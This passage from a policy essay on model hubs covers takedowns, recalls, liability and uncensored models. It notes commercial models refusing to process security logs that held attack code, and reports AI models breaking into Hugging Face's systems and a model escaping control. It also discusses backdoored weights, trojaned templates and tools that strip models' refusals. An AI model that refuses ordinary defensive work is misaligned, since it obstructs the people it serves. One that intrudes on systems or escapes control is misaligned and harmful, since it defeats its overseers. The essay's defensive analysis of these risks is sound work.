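Hugging Face cannot remove a file from Ollama, but it can send Ollama the file's hash so that Ollama can look for copies. Hubs could share these hashes automatically. Hash matching would still miss altered copies, such as the six earlier repositories whose script was nearly identical to the one in the fake OpenAI project. A person has to look for those, starting with the attacker's other uploads.

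Users sometimes preserve banned models. When the image-model site Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people, it gave uploaders a short time before removal. Its users organised on Discord to archive the models and upload them again to Hugging Face, where 404 Media counted about 5,000. The episode is a good reason for a hub not to announce a takedown in advance, although these models had not been tampered with and few people would want to preserve one known to steal passwords.

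The hub should test every model whose page names the disabled one as its parent, and tell the owners what it found, because these derived models may still be malicious. A converter that reads only a GGUF file's metadata and tensors would drop Mir2k's hidden program but could keep the malicious template. A backdoor in the weights might survive compression or further training. Removing all derived models automatically would punish volunteers for copies that may be harmless.

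### The Amazon recall order

An American regulator has already required a platform to contact people who bought dangerous products from outside sellers. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) found that Amazon was legally a distributor of goods that outside sellers sold through its Fulfilled by Amazon programme. These included faulty carbon monoxide detectors, hairdryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that did not meet fire-safety standards. CPSC said Amazon had not adequately warned the public or encouraged customers to return or destroy the products.

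Amazon replied that it had told customers to stop using the items and had issued refunds. According to Carrier Management (2024), the agency objected that Amazon's messages mentioned only "potential" safety issues and that customers received store credit instead of refunds. A hub could easily understate the danger in the same way by telling people that a model "may have breached our content policy" when it contains a program that steals passwords.

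The final order, issued in January 2025, covers more than 400,000 products. CPSC's *Amazon Ordered to Implement Notification and Refund Remedies* explains that Amazon must post each recall on its site the day the agency publishes it. It must also email the original buyers and put a notice on their "Your Orders" pages. Anyone who proves they disposed of the product gets a full refund. For at least five years, Amazon must keep the recall notices online and send the agency monthly progress reports.

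Amazon challenged the order in court in March 2025. Amazon (2025) argued in its complaint that the agency had singled it out instead of making a general rule, even though the agency's acting chairman had conceded that the law was not perfectly clear. According to CPSC, a federal court in Maryland ruled for the agency and dismissed the challenge on 24 November 2026. Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026) reports that Amazon said it was reviewing its options and had already carried out many of the remedies. The order stands, though Amazon may still appeal.

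The order does not bind model hubs, because it rests on a consumer product law and Amazon handled the goods through its own fulfilment programme. But the reasons for notifying buyers also apply to a hub, since it stores every file and delivers every copy downloaded from its site. The refund is the only major part of the order with no equivalent for free downloads. More than five years passed between the agency's complaint and the court's ruling, whereas a warning about a password stealer has to go out within hours. Lawmakers would therefore have to set the duty in advance instead of leaving it to individual cases.

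### Download records, hash lists and advisories

Amazon has a record of who bought each product, but a model hub knows much less about who downloaded a model, because people can download most public models without signing in. When users do sign in, the hub could record the account, repository, version and date of each download, and email those users if the model turns out to be malicious.

These records would be sensitive because the models a person downloads may reveal health worries, sexual interests or political views, and a company's downloads may reveal what it plans to build. If Nvidia buys Hugging Face, it could learn which models its competitors are using. A hub should use the records only for recalls and delete them after a fixed period. Six months would match the EU rule that marketplaces must contact people who bought an illegal product in the previous six months. It would cover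 nearly all of the 2026 cases, but some of the malicious models that MalHug found in 2024 dated from 2022, so the records could miss people who downloaded those models early.

A list of revoked hashes would protect privacy better. The software that loads models would regularly fetch the list and compare it with the files on the user's machine, so the hub would never learn what anyone had downloaded. The list would be small. If Ali and Case's rate of 39 malicious models per 100,000 held across all of Hugging Face, the site would have about 1,280. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so even with ten files per model the list would be about 410 kilobytes.

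Such a list would also catch renamed files and copies from mirror sites, and it would reach people who never signed in. It would miss a file if an attacker changed a single byte, though listing the hashes of malicious chat templates separately would catch a template moved to another model. The makers of programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio would also have to take part. Nobody seems to have tried this for models on a large scale.

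Whoever controls the list could stop a model from loading on millions of machines. The hub should therefore publish every entry with its reasons, and the software should show a warning that a user can override. If the list silently blocked files, a mistake or an entry added for commercial reasons would do far more damage than an ordinary takedown.

Public advisories reach people neither method covers, but they come from many sources and sometimes conflict. ThreatRoundup tells anyone who downloaded one of the five GGUF models to delete it. KIberblick advises people to stop using the file, but not to delete anything until they know whether it is needed as evidence. It also warns against ending the Trojan's process, because that would crash Windows, and recommends changing passwords from a clean device.

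KIberblick's advice is better for a company that may have to investigate a theft, while deleting the file is reasonable for someone at home who never ran the command. The hub should publish one advisory that covers both cases and lists the file hashes, the dangerous versions and the traces to look for. It can post the advisory at the disabled repository's address, where returning users will see it, and link to it in the error message that programs receive when they request the model.

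### Test models, false reports and appeals

Reports are sometimes wrong. In a discussion titled *Illegal or restricted content*, a user reported a 44-byte file as illegal. The researcher who uploaded it explained that the file demonstrated a bug in a GGUF reader and that the repository was clearly labelled as security research. The user apologised and admitted they hadn't checked. A trained reviewer could probably have resolved the report in minutes.

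Hugging Face's ban on malicious code, as ConductAtlas quotes it, has no exemption for research. GitHub allows people to publish malware and exploits for study, but recommends that they describe the danger clearly and give a contact address. In rare cases of widespread abuse, it restricts access, usually by requiring a login, and tries to notify the owner. GitHub treats the npm registry differently because people use it mainly to install and run code.

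A model hub serves both purposes, so neither rule fits it well. It could allow test models if the uploader declares them and approves each person who wants access, and if download tools refuse to load them by default. The payload should also do something harmless, such as creating an empty file. A warning label like star23's is not enough, because it does not protect someone whose program loads the model automatically.

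False reports by competitors are harder to deal with. No published case seems to involve one on a model hub, but people have used fraudulent copyright notices against competitors' websites. According to two ConductAtlas records, anyone who sends Hugging Face a complaint confirms that it is truthful, and the company treats reports as content that must follow the policy. Hugging Face could therefore suspend people who lie, though it does not say that it will.

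Hubs should quarantine a model before deleting it, as PyPI does with packages, mainly because the model may turn out to be legitimate. But even a short block can disrupt many users. The legitimate model that JFrog found wrongly labelled as suspicious was downloaded more than 4,000 times an hour. If a report concerns a recent change to a widely used model, the hub should block only the new version and serve the previous one. It should first check that the previous version is clean, because Mir2k's first versions already contained the Trojan.

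An uploader who disagrees with a decision can email Hugging Face, which promises to review the complaint diligently but gives no deadline. Its copyright procedure does set a deadline, giving a claimant 14 business days to sue after a valid counter-notice. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, accepts appeals both from users whose content it removed and from people whose reports it did not act on. A hub should accept both kinds of appeal for malware, because wrongly rejecting a report can leave users exposed. The model should stay blocked during an uploader's appeal unless a reviewer finds that the original evidence was wrong.

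### Time limits and notices

The following time limits would suit a hub of Hugging Face's size. The limits for examining a report and deciding on it start when the hub receives the report. If they started only after the hub had confirmed the problem, it could leave a report unread without missing a deadline.

| Duty | Time limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Examine a report that identifies the file and describes the danger | 24 hours after the report, with a target of four | PyPI handled 92 per cent of malware reports within a day and 66 per cent within four hours |
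| Block the model temporarily | As soon as a reviewer finds the report credible | Users downloaded the GGUF models 379 more times before the takedown |
| Publish an advisory | The day of the block | Amazon must post recalls the same day |
| Send hashes to other hubs | 24 hours after the block | Ollama's copy outlasted the takedown on Hugging Face |
| Decide whether to remove or restore the model | Four days after the report | PyPI's hardest cases took up to four days |
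| Email known downloaders and add the file to the revocation list | 24 hours after confirming the danger | About 86 per cent of the GGUF downloads came before Düzgün published |
| Keep the files and the case record, with no public access | One year after the decision | EU users have six months to complain, and an outside body then normally has 90 days |

The time limits for examining reports have the best support, because PyPI met them with one full-time safety employee. Four days should also be enough to test a reported backdoor if the report includes the trigger. Without the trigger, the hub may need longer and should tell the reporter and the uploader why.

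Much less is known about how many people will act on an emailed warning. Android users kept harmful apps for about three weeks on average after a security app first warned them, so a hub should not rely on a single message. If the software that loads a model checks a revocation list, it can repeat the warning each time someone opens the model, which is when the warning is most useful.

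## Models whose safeguards were removed openly

Scanning, signing and recall protect people from models that are not what they seem. But some publishers openly say they have removed a model's refusals, its trained tendency to decline harmful requests. People download these models because they want that change. Any harm usually falls on someone else, such as a scam victim, who will never see the model's page.

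### What Hugging Face hosts

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed, about 0.2 per cent of the models on the hub, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026, on the news site Transformer). NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that the number of models altered by one common method rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 by May 2026. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already counted 11,598 "uncensored" models, but that count included some whose makers had never added safeguards.

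In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards, though users had to accept conditions to get the files. Other accounts were still marketing models for cyberattacks, and one said its model had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it had removed one such model and left others up.

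In tests by Anthropic that Stokel-Walker cites, GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, and a version without safeguards complied with every harmful request in a separate test. Most uncensored models are probably much less capable. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 41 per cent have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough for a laptop.

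### What the rule on malicious code covers

Hugging Face's policy bans "Content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The policy also bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code".

A file that steals passwords plainly breaks this rule, but a model without refusals is harder to classify because its maker may have designed it only to answer every question. The word "attempts" is also unclear, because a model generates nothing until someone prompts it. If the rule covers any model that can be made to write malware, it covers many ordinary models, since users can often bypass their refusals. Limiting the rule to models intended for attacks would allow most uncensored models.

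The rule's position in the policy suggests the narrower reading. It appears under a heading about platform abuse, security violations and spam, ConductAtlas shows.

Hugging Face's terms let it remove anything at its discretion, so it can act without settling the question. But uploaders cannot tell from the policy what is allowed, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the October removal followed a general rule.

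### The dispute over mass distribution

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that Hugging Face is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but thinks it is worse to offer everyone models with the safeguards already removed. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, worries that these models give anyone, whatever their intentions, capabilities close to the best available.

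There is some evidence of misuse. NPR reports that someone in a chat room supporting Islamic State claimed to have used an uncensored model to research a bombing. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls was pointed to a tool for removing safeguards. These anecdotes show that criminals are interested in models without safeguards, but not how much additional harm these models have caused.

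The tool's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, compares AI models to search engines, which criminals also use. He objects to a few large companies deciding what a model may output, and argues that restrictions would leave only the powerful with unrestricted models. Other people quoted by NPR see practical uses for unrestricted models, including security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

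When Hugging Face's security team investigated the July 2026 intrusion, commercial models refused to process the logs because the logs contained attack code, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. The team used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. This is good evidence that refusals can obstruct defenders, but weaker evidence that defenders need models with their safeguards removed, because OpenMined does not describe the team's copy as modified.

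Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make it possible to remove refusals, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

Two studies of the applications built on these models do not settle the dispute. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications on GitHub and classified 25 per cent as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues classified 14 of 229, or 6 per cent, as malicious, all of them for erotic role-play or storytelling. 10a Labs used a language model to classify the applications and did not measure its accuracy, whereas Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review theirs. The true share of malicious applications is therefore uncertain, but neither study found that most were plainly malicious.

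Woodward's argument is strongest for people who could not remove the safeguards themselves, and there are fewer of them now. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 newly uncensored models per month before Weidmann's tool came out in late 2025, and about 338 per month afterwards. Taking down models that are already uncensored therefore hinders criminals less than it would have in 2024.

### Intended, realised and potential uses

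Gorwa and Veale suggest that a hub could judge a model by what its maker intended, what people have done with it, or what people could do with it. They compare these tests to legal rules based on intent, knowledge and strict liability.

Hugging Face's policy mixes all three. The word "designed" refers to intention, and some of the policy's other rules concern how people use content. One clause, apparently for Australian users, requires uploaders to minimise the risk that their content "could be used" to generate child abuse or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas.

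**Intended use** takes the least work to judge, because a moderator can start with the model's name and description. GitHub applies a broader version of this test to synthetic media tools, also considering how a project is configured, what support its maintainers give and which outside sites it links to. A test of intended use would explain the October takedown, but it could also catch models for penetration testers, who attack computer systems with the owner's permission and call their work offensive security.

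Uploaders can also avoid the test by saying less about a model's purpose. Among the models that Lin and colleagues identified, only 413, or under 4 per cent, declared a use in offensive cybersecurity. Hugging Face removed one version of GLM-5.3 but left up another with almost the same name, minus the words about offensive cyber.

A hub that waits for **realised misuse** can act on facts instead of guesses about motive. But people run these models on their own computers, where the hub cannot see what they do, and someone will misuse almost any popular model. 10a Labs found one family of uncensored models in 499 applications, including general chatbots and a malware generator. Removing the family because of the malware generator would affect all the other applications, so it makes more sense to act against the malware generator itself.

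Removing models based on their potential uses would cover far too much. Since anyone can remove GLM-5.3's safeguards, the original has nearly the same potential uses as the altered copy, and a hub that applied the test consistently would have to remove both. The test is more workable for a narrow capability with few legitimate uses, such as making sexual images of real people without their consent.

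### Sexual deepfakes and displacement between hubs

Many deepfake models are small add-ons that make an image generator reproduce one person's likeness. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found nearly 35,000 deepfake models, most of them on Civitai. These models had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022.

In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, which did not want to be associated with non-consensual pornography. 404 Media reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. Roughly 5,000 of these, about a tenth, turned up on Hugging Face. The real share could be higher, since users were still uploading copies when 404 Media counted them.

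The copies on Hugging Face were also harder to find. Uploaders gave them names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not show them. Users had to go to a separate website that described each model and linked to its copy. The ban moved some of the supply to another hub, but it probably reduced casual access.

The separate website also moved the evidence of intent off the hub. A moderator who looked only at the Hugging Face page would see nothing wrong, so platforms have good reason to consider outside sites, as GitHub does. Hash matching would work well here, because people who want to preserve a model have less reason to alter the file than someone spreading malware. 404 Media found the copies using a list of the deleted models' hashes that researchers at the University of Zurich had.

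404 Media notes that Hugging Face's policy does not explicitly ban models of real people, and that a model of Vladimir Putin could be used for satire. But even a clear rule achieves little if the hub does not enforce it. The policy bans sexual content created without consent, yet Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models whose file names made their pornographic purpose explicit. When Transformer sent Hugging Face the models' addresses in July 2025, the company removed some of them but did not ban the most prolific uploaders.

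General image editors can do similar harm without being trained on a particular person. In July 2026, AI Forensics published tests of nine models behind prominent image-editing demos on Hugging Face. When given an AI-generated picture of a person and asked for a topless version, seven of them produced one. The group also used a language model to read the code of popular demos, and found that only 3 per cent checked their output for explicit content and none checked users' requests.

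AI Forensics then ran its own image-editing demos for a week, recording users' requests and returning only an error message. Of 1,081 different requests, 73 per cent were sexual, and 83 per cent of those were to undress or sexualise the person in the picture. About 53 requests targeted a minor. People who got an error may have reworded their request and tried again, so it is doubtful that the 73 per cent is a lower bound. AI Forensics calls it one because it had not advertised the demos for sexual content. Even a much lower figure would justify checks on demos that Hugging Face runs on its own machines.

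In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a demo can produce such images. This suggests that a hub can test for potential use when it looks for one specific capability. An EU ban that was due to apply from 2 December 2026 covers AI systems designed to make non-consensual intimate images and systems without reasonable safeguards against making them, which combines two of Gorwa and Veale's tests. Because the ban applies to systems, it fits demos better than bare weights.

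Uncensored language models also spread between hubs. Lin and colleagues found a third of the models they had identified on five other platforms. 10a Labs found that others had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times on Hugging Face, and concluded that removing originals does not meaningfully reduce supply. But copying was uneven. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 of the 8,164 copies, so many other models may have few or none.

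Three accounts made 52 per cent of the copies, so rules for those accounts would have much more effect than removing originals one by one. 10a Labs also found that growth in applications tracked ease of installation more closely than the number of models. This evidence rests only on timing, but it suggests that making a model harder to get can reduce its use even if copies survive elsewhere.

### Two separate duties

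A hub should have separate duties for tampered models and openly dangerous ones. A publisher who openly removes a model's refusals has not tampered with it in the sense used here, because the change is disclosed. But if the publisher also says the model is for cyberattacks, that statement is the best evidence for restricting it. A single rule that penalized such statements would encourage publishers to hide their changes, which would make tampering harder to detect.

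The duty over tampering should cover every model, including uncensored ones, since Mir2k's operator used the label "uncensored" to attract people to infected files. The second duty should cover only a short list of serious harms to other people. It requires more judgement about purpose, so a hub will often need to hear from the publisher before deciding, whereas it should block a password stealer immediately.

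A hub should require publishers to label any model whose refusals they have removed, and should carry the label over to any copy that names the model as its parent. This would help companies avoid accidentally building a customer service chatbot on such a model. It would not deter criminals, who may use the label to find these models. The hub could limit that effect by keeping labelled models off its trending list and out of default search results.

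A label that honestly discloses the removal of safeguards may still be incomplete. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) tested models on 21,600 decisions under uncertainty and found that removing refusals also affected their other behaviour. The publisher should therefore state on the label what it tested after making the change.

Hugging Face already has a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes as a way to avoid unrequested violent and sexual content. Visitors can dismiss the tag's warning with one click, and the model's owner has to approve the tag if someone else proposes it. The hub should be able to add a required label without the owner's consent.

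**Access conditions.** Hugging Face says that when its community flags a model as high-risk, the company may ask the owner to make it private or restrict who can download it, instead of disabling it. Gorwa and Veale report that before the company blocked GPT-4chan, its chief executive was willing to leave the model up with stronger disclaimers and no browser demo.

Restricted downloads would best suit the few highly capable models marketed for cyberattacks. The hub should run the approval process itself, because an uploader who wants a wide audience has little reason to turn anyone away. Users could sign in and state their purpose, which would slow casual misuse and leave a record for investigators. But users can lie, and one approved user could upload the model elsewhere. The hub should also approve independent researchers, or it would confirm Weidmann's fear that only powerful institutions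 will have unrestricted models.

The hub should remove a model made to produce sexual images of a real person without their consent. Access conditions are the wrong remedy because every approved user could still harm that person.

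## How strict the duties should be and who should bear them

Four parties could stop a malicious model from doing harm: the uploader, the hub, the makers of the software that loads it, and the organisation that deploys it. If none of them does, the law has to decide who pays for the damage and how careful that party should have been.

### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

Many legal economists want liability to fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm with the least effort. If 1,000 companies download a model with custom code and each spends an hour reading that code, they spend 1,000 hours finding what one reviewer at the hub could find in one. Sharkey's *Products Liability in the Digital Age* (2022) argues that American courts use this reasoning when they hold online marketplaces liable for dangerous goods. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Who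 Moderates the Moderators?* applies the same principle to websites and calls Section 230 a departure from the normal rules for intermediaries.

Attackers could prevent the harm simply by not attacking, but they are usually anonymous, and many are judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay damages even if a victim found them. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter them, so most of the burden has to fall on someone else.

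Developers of loading software can protect all their users with one safe default, as PyTorch did when it restricted what a pickle file can call. Many of these developers are volunteers who give their work away, and the risk of paying damages could persuade them to stop. Hugging Face differs because it both runs the hub and writes the transformers library.

An organisation that deploys a model can isolate it from important systems and test it for the behaviour that would do the most harm. More than 15 per cent of companies' AI projects rely on open models from public repositories, according to War on the Rocks. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee also focused on deployers, questioning Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor about their use of Chinese models. Relying on deployers to take precautions does not help someone who runs a model at home,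 as Mir2k's targets did.

| Kind of tampering | Best placed to prevent it | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs on loading | Makers of loading software, through safe defaults | The hub, which can block known malware |
| Altered template or hidden bytes | The hub, which receives every version first | Makers of loading software |
| Behaviour trained into the weights | The deploying organisation, which knows its own risks | The hub, for popular models and reported triggers |
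| Impersonation | The hub, which controls names and accounts | The real publisher, who can report fakes |
| Hijacked publisher account | The publisher, who holds the password and signing key | The hub, which can require two-factor login |

The third row is the least certain because nobody can reliably find a well-hidden backdoor, however much they spend. The deployer merely has the best chance of limiting the damage. If an attacker breaks into the hub itself, the hub is clearly the cheapest avoider.

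### Broad immunity and its critics

Under broad immunity, the hub is not liable for what its users upload. Church (2026), in *EU*, a blog post for the law firm Linklaters, gives the practical argument for it. Most platforms receive too much material to review before publication, so a platform liable for everything must either filter aggressively, removing harmless material too, or accept a large risk. EFF's *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* (2026) adds that responsibility for unlawful speech should rest mainly with the speaker, and that liability would encourage platforms to monitor everyone. Johnson likewise wants governments to pursue the fraudsters.

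These arguments concern speech and advertising. They are weaker for malware, which a hub can often confirm by running the file. Excessive filtering is still a worry, because Hugging Face's scanners have flagged many harmless models.

In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) reject the economic case for broad immunity. They argue that lawmakers in 1996 had little research to guide them, overestimated how far market pressure would make platforms police bad actors, and could not foresee cheap automated monitoring. They also question the fear that liability stifles innovation, citing a study of medical devices in which high liability, on average, increased demand for new technology more than it discouraged invention. That finding may not apply to volunteers who publish models. Hospitals can buy safer devices to protect themselves from lawsuits, but volunteers have no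 similar reason to innovate.

Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, provide a formal model. A platform hosts safe and harmful firms and chooses an effort level *e*, which is also its probability of catching each harmful firm. The effort costs *c(e)*. Let λ be the share of firms that are harmful, θ the probability that dealing with one of them injures a user, *w* the damages the platform then pays, and *p* the price it charges a firm for each interaction. Their profit formula implies that a platform which makes some effort will choose the level at which

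c′(e) = λ(θw − p).

The left side is the cost of a little more effort, and the right side is what that effort saves the platform. A hub that charges uploaders nothing has *p* = 0. If it is also immune, *w* = 0, so the model predicts no effort. But Hugging Face scans uploads, presumably to protect its reputation and keep its paying customers.

In a second version of the model, users can refuse to deal with a firm. If users can see how much effort the platform makes and bear all the harm themselves, liability is unnecessary and may make things worse. But a hub's users can't see how often its scanners miss malware, and a stolen password often harms other people too. Publishing test results would help users judge the scanners but wouldn't address the harm to others.

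Hua and Spier's model does not support unlimited liability either. The best amount can be less than the full harm, because very large damages lead platforms to check too much. In their basic model, this is partly because a harmful firm's gains count as a benefit to society, which makes sense for a careless advertiser but not for a password thief. False alarms are a better reason to limit a hub's liability, since much of the harm they cause falls on honest uploaders.

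Zennyo (2023) is more cautious in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* In his model, liability tends to help less when sellers are judgment-proof, but more if the platform can invest in screening them. So the case for making a hub liable is good for malicious code, which it can screen for, and much weaker for trained-in backdoors.

### Negligence, a safe harbour or strict liability

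Under a negligence standard, the hub pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. This standard adapts as tools improve, because a precaution that was unreasonable to expect in 2024 may be routine now. But the hub learns what the standard required only after a lawsuit, and judges may find a danger obvious in hindsight. A volunteer-run hub could run out of money before a court ruled that it had been careful enough.

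A conditional safe harbour lists precautions in advance and protects any hub that takes them from liability. Hubs know what is required, and courts don't have to decide whether a hub's scanners were good enough. The main objection is that hubs would take only the listed precautions, and attackers could read the list too. A regulator would need to revise the list at least yearly, and large companies would lobby to have their own products included. The safe harbour also gives hubs no incentive to take the precautions unless they would otherwise face some liability.

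Strict liability would make the hub pay for harm even if it had taken every reasonable precaution, which would give it a reason to develop precautions that no court or regulator had thought of. Hua and Spier (2023) find in *Platform Liability Rules* that a platform's pricing affects whether strict liability or negligence works better. A hub that gives models away can't raise prices to cover the cost of liability, so it would have to absorb that cost or accept fewer uploads. The easiest uploads to refuse would be those from unknown people, including most students and volunteers.

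Strict liability makes sense for a narrower group of harms, those caused by the hub's own software or by a break-in to its systems. The hub controls its software and security, and it could not easily avoid this liability by refusing uploads from strangers.

### A worked negligence example

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand expressed negligence as a formula. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. Since few precautions work every time, *B* should be compared with the expected loss that the precaution would prevent.

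Suppose a hub of Hugging Face's size could pay people to read all new custom code. The first figure below is an estimate from data, and the others are assumptions.

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| New repositories with custom code | 21,900 a year |
| Cost of each review, including the delay to the uploader | $20 |
| Harmful repositories that the reviews would stop | 20 a year |
| Downloads each would otherwise get | 300 |
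| Share of downloads that lead to a compromised machine | 2% |
| Loss per compromised machine | $5,000 |

The reviews cost $438,000 a year and prevent losses of $600,000, so a hub that skipped them would be negligent. But if only 0.5 per cent of downloads led to a compromised machine, the reviews would prevent $150,000 in losses, and skipping them would be reasonable. Skipping them would be negligent only if the share were above about 1.5 per cent. Nobody has measured this share well, but the small sum the Qwen2 miners earned suggests it can be low.

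A backdoor might cause $1 billion of damage, for instance by putting the same security hole into software at many companies. Searching every upload for triggers would cost about $2.6 million a year in computing, on the earlier assumptions for Microsoft's scanner. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent would add about 12,800 false alarms. If each takes $2,000 of a specialist's time, the total is about $28 million a year. The table shows the expected loss prevented each year.

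| Assumed chance of such a backdoor in a year | Test stops 80% | Test stops 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40 million | $10 million |
| 1% | $8 million | $2 million |

Skipping the test would be negligent only if the chance were 5 per cent and the test stopped 80 per cent of backdoors. An attacker who knows how the test works could easily bring the test's success rate below 80 per cent.

The result is very different if the hub tests only its 1,000 most downloaded models. Monthly testing would cost about $264,000 a year, including the cost of ten false alarms each month. Suppose these models carry half the total risk and the test stops only 20 per cent of backdoors. Testing would still be worth its cost if a backdoor causing $1 billion in damage appeared more than once in about 380 years. If the false-positive rate rose from 1 to 10 per cent, the threshold would be once in about 41 years.

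A court would struggle with this calculation because there is no confirmed case from which to estimate *P*. Damages beyond what a company can pay also add little deterrence. A $1 billion judgment would deter Hugging Face little more than a $500 million one, since either is several times its annual revenue. For rare and severe harms, it makes more sense for a regulator to set the precautions in advance than for courts to decide them afterwards. Negligence can work for common malware, though a safe harbour would make it much easier for small hubs to know what they must do.

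### Where companies, researchers and legislators stand

Bolt's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that existing cyber laws are likely to be sufficient for governing AI. Existing law makes most of the known attacks crimes, but it has few rules on what a hub must do beforehand. Delangue was discussing AI regulation in general, and his company would bear the cost of new duties on hubs.

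He does support at least one new rule, compulsory disclosure of cyberattacks by AI agents, including records of what the agents did. He called for it after OpenAI's models broke into his company's systems, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks*. The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* reports that he stopped short of backing a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security slow or shut down a model that had escaped control.

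Security researchers have mostly asked for technical measures, such as better scans and published detection rates, and have said less about who should pay damages. Many work for companies that sell scanners and would gain customers from a scanning duty.

The House committees' chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later created a $5 billion programme to remove. They point out that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower and that replacing one can take months. This is a good argument for keeping records of which models a company uses. It is a weaker argument for duties on hubs, because the chairmen worry mainly about models that their real publishers released openly.

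### Compulsory assessment in China

China already requires AI developers to submit documentation and pass a security assessment before deployment, according to Remler's *Red Lines* (2026). The country's internet regulator keeps a central registry of AI products offered to the public. The rules also require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values", and they give the authorities access to training data and model parameters.

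The James Madison Institute, an American advocacy group, cites these Chinese rules as a warning that government checkpoints expand once they exist. Remler likewise sees the Chinese system as a tool of political control. Neither source describes a duty on model hubs to look for malware, so China offers no direct test of one.

The Chinese hub ModelScope had no automatic malware scan when Siddiq and colleagues examined it in October 2025, three years after China began requiring platforms to register their algorithms. Broad assessment rules can evidently leave out a basic security check. A duty to run a specific check for a specific danger would be more useful, and harder for a government to expand into control over models' output.

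### Side effects of strict duties

Some security costs are much the same for every hub. A volunteer-run site with 500 models needs a scanner, a reporting channel and someone to answer reports, just as a site with three million does. If the law imposes the same duties on every hub, small ones may close and leave uploaders more dependent on Hugging Face, but if it exempts small hubs completely, attackers can upload tampered models there instead. Zennyo adds that rules aimed only at established platforms can discourage new ones from entering, perhaps because a safer incumbent is harder to compete with.

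Market concentration also gives a hub less reason to protect its users voluntarily. In one case that Spier (2023) models, competition between two platforms makes liability unnecessary if users see them as close substitutes, but not if users strongly prefer one. Hugging Face has at least ten times as many models as either OpenCSG or ModelScope, so few users would leave because of poor malware scanning.

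Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would add a conflict of interest. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) raises the question of whether Nvidia will steer developers towards its own products. Huang says that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips to build or run models through the hub. But an analyst told SiliconANGLE that Nvidia could see which models and datasets are gaining popularity weeks before the technology press does. Every security duty that requires the hub to collect more data on downloads would add to that advantage.

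In Zennyo's model, liability also tends to be less beneficial when a platform sells its own goods alongside other sellers'. A hub owned by Nvidia could respond to liability by treating outside publishers worse, since their models compete with Nvidia's. Published security rules would help, but a regulator should also have independent reviewers compare how the hub treats Nvidia's models and competing ones.

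If the rules become too strict, people can share models without a hub. Gorwa and Veale describe Shoggoth, a peer-to-peer marketplace designed to resist moderation. When Meta limited its first LLaMA model to researchers, people soon put it on BitTorrent, which passes pieces of a file between users' computers. BitTorrent checks that each piece matches the file the user asked for, but no company scans the file, removes it or warns the people who have it.

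Malware checks alone are unlikely to drive many people away from hosting platforms, since hardly anyone wants a model that steals passwords. Long delays, identity checks and bans on uncensored models would give people stronger reasons to leave. This is another argument for keeping the duty to address tampering separate from rules about openly dangerous models.

### Duties scaled to size and reach

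Staff and revenue are better measures of what a hub can afford than the number of models it hosts, because anyone can inflate that number by uploading thousands of copies. The EU's definition of a small firm already uses similar measures. But a small hub can host a very popular model, so some duties should depend on how many people the model reaches.

| What triggers the duty | Extra duties |
|---|---|
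| Running any public hub | Automatic checks for known malware and broken format rules; a way to report models |
| At least 50 staff, or more than €10 million in turnover | Human review of the riskiest files; deadlines for handling reports; published performance figures |
| Dominating the market | Yearly outside audit; private area for test uploads |
| A model about to appear on a trending list | A person checks the account and files before the hub promotes it |
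| A model among a large hub's 1,000 most downloaded | Fresh review after each change; backdoor tests once their error rates are known |

Attackers can inflate download counts, but under this scheme that would bring their model to a reviewer's attention sooner. They could instead split an attack across many unpopular copies, which would avoid the last two duties but not the basic checks. Small hubs could run those checks with free software and shared lists of malicious files, and a public body or an industry fund could maintain the lists.

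### Voluntary security codes

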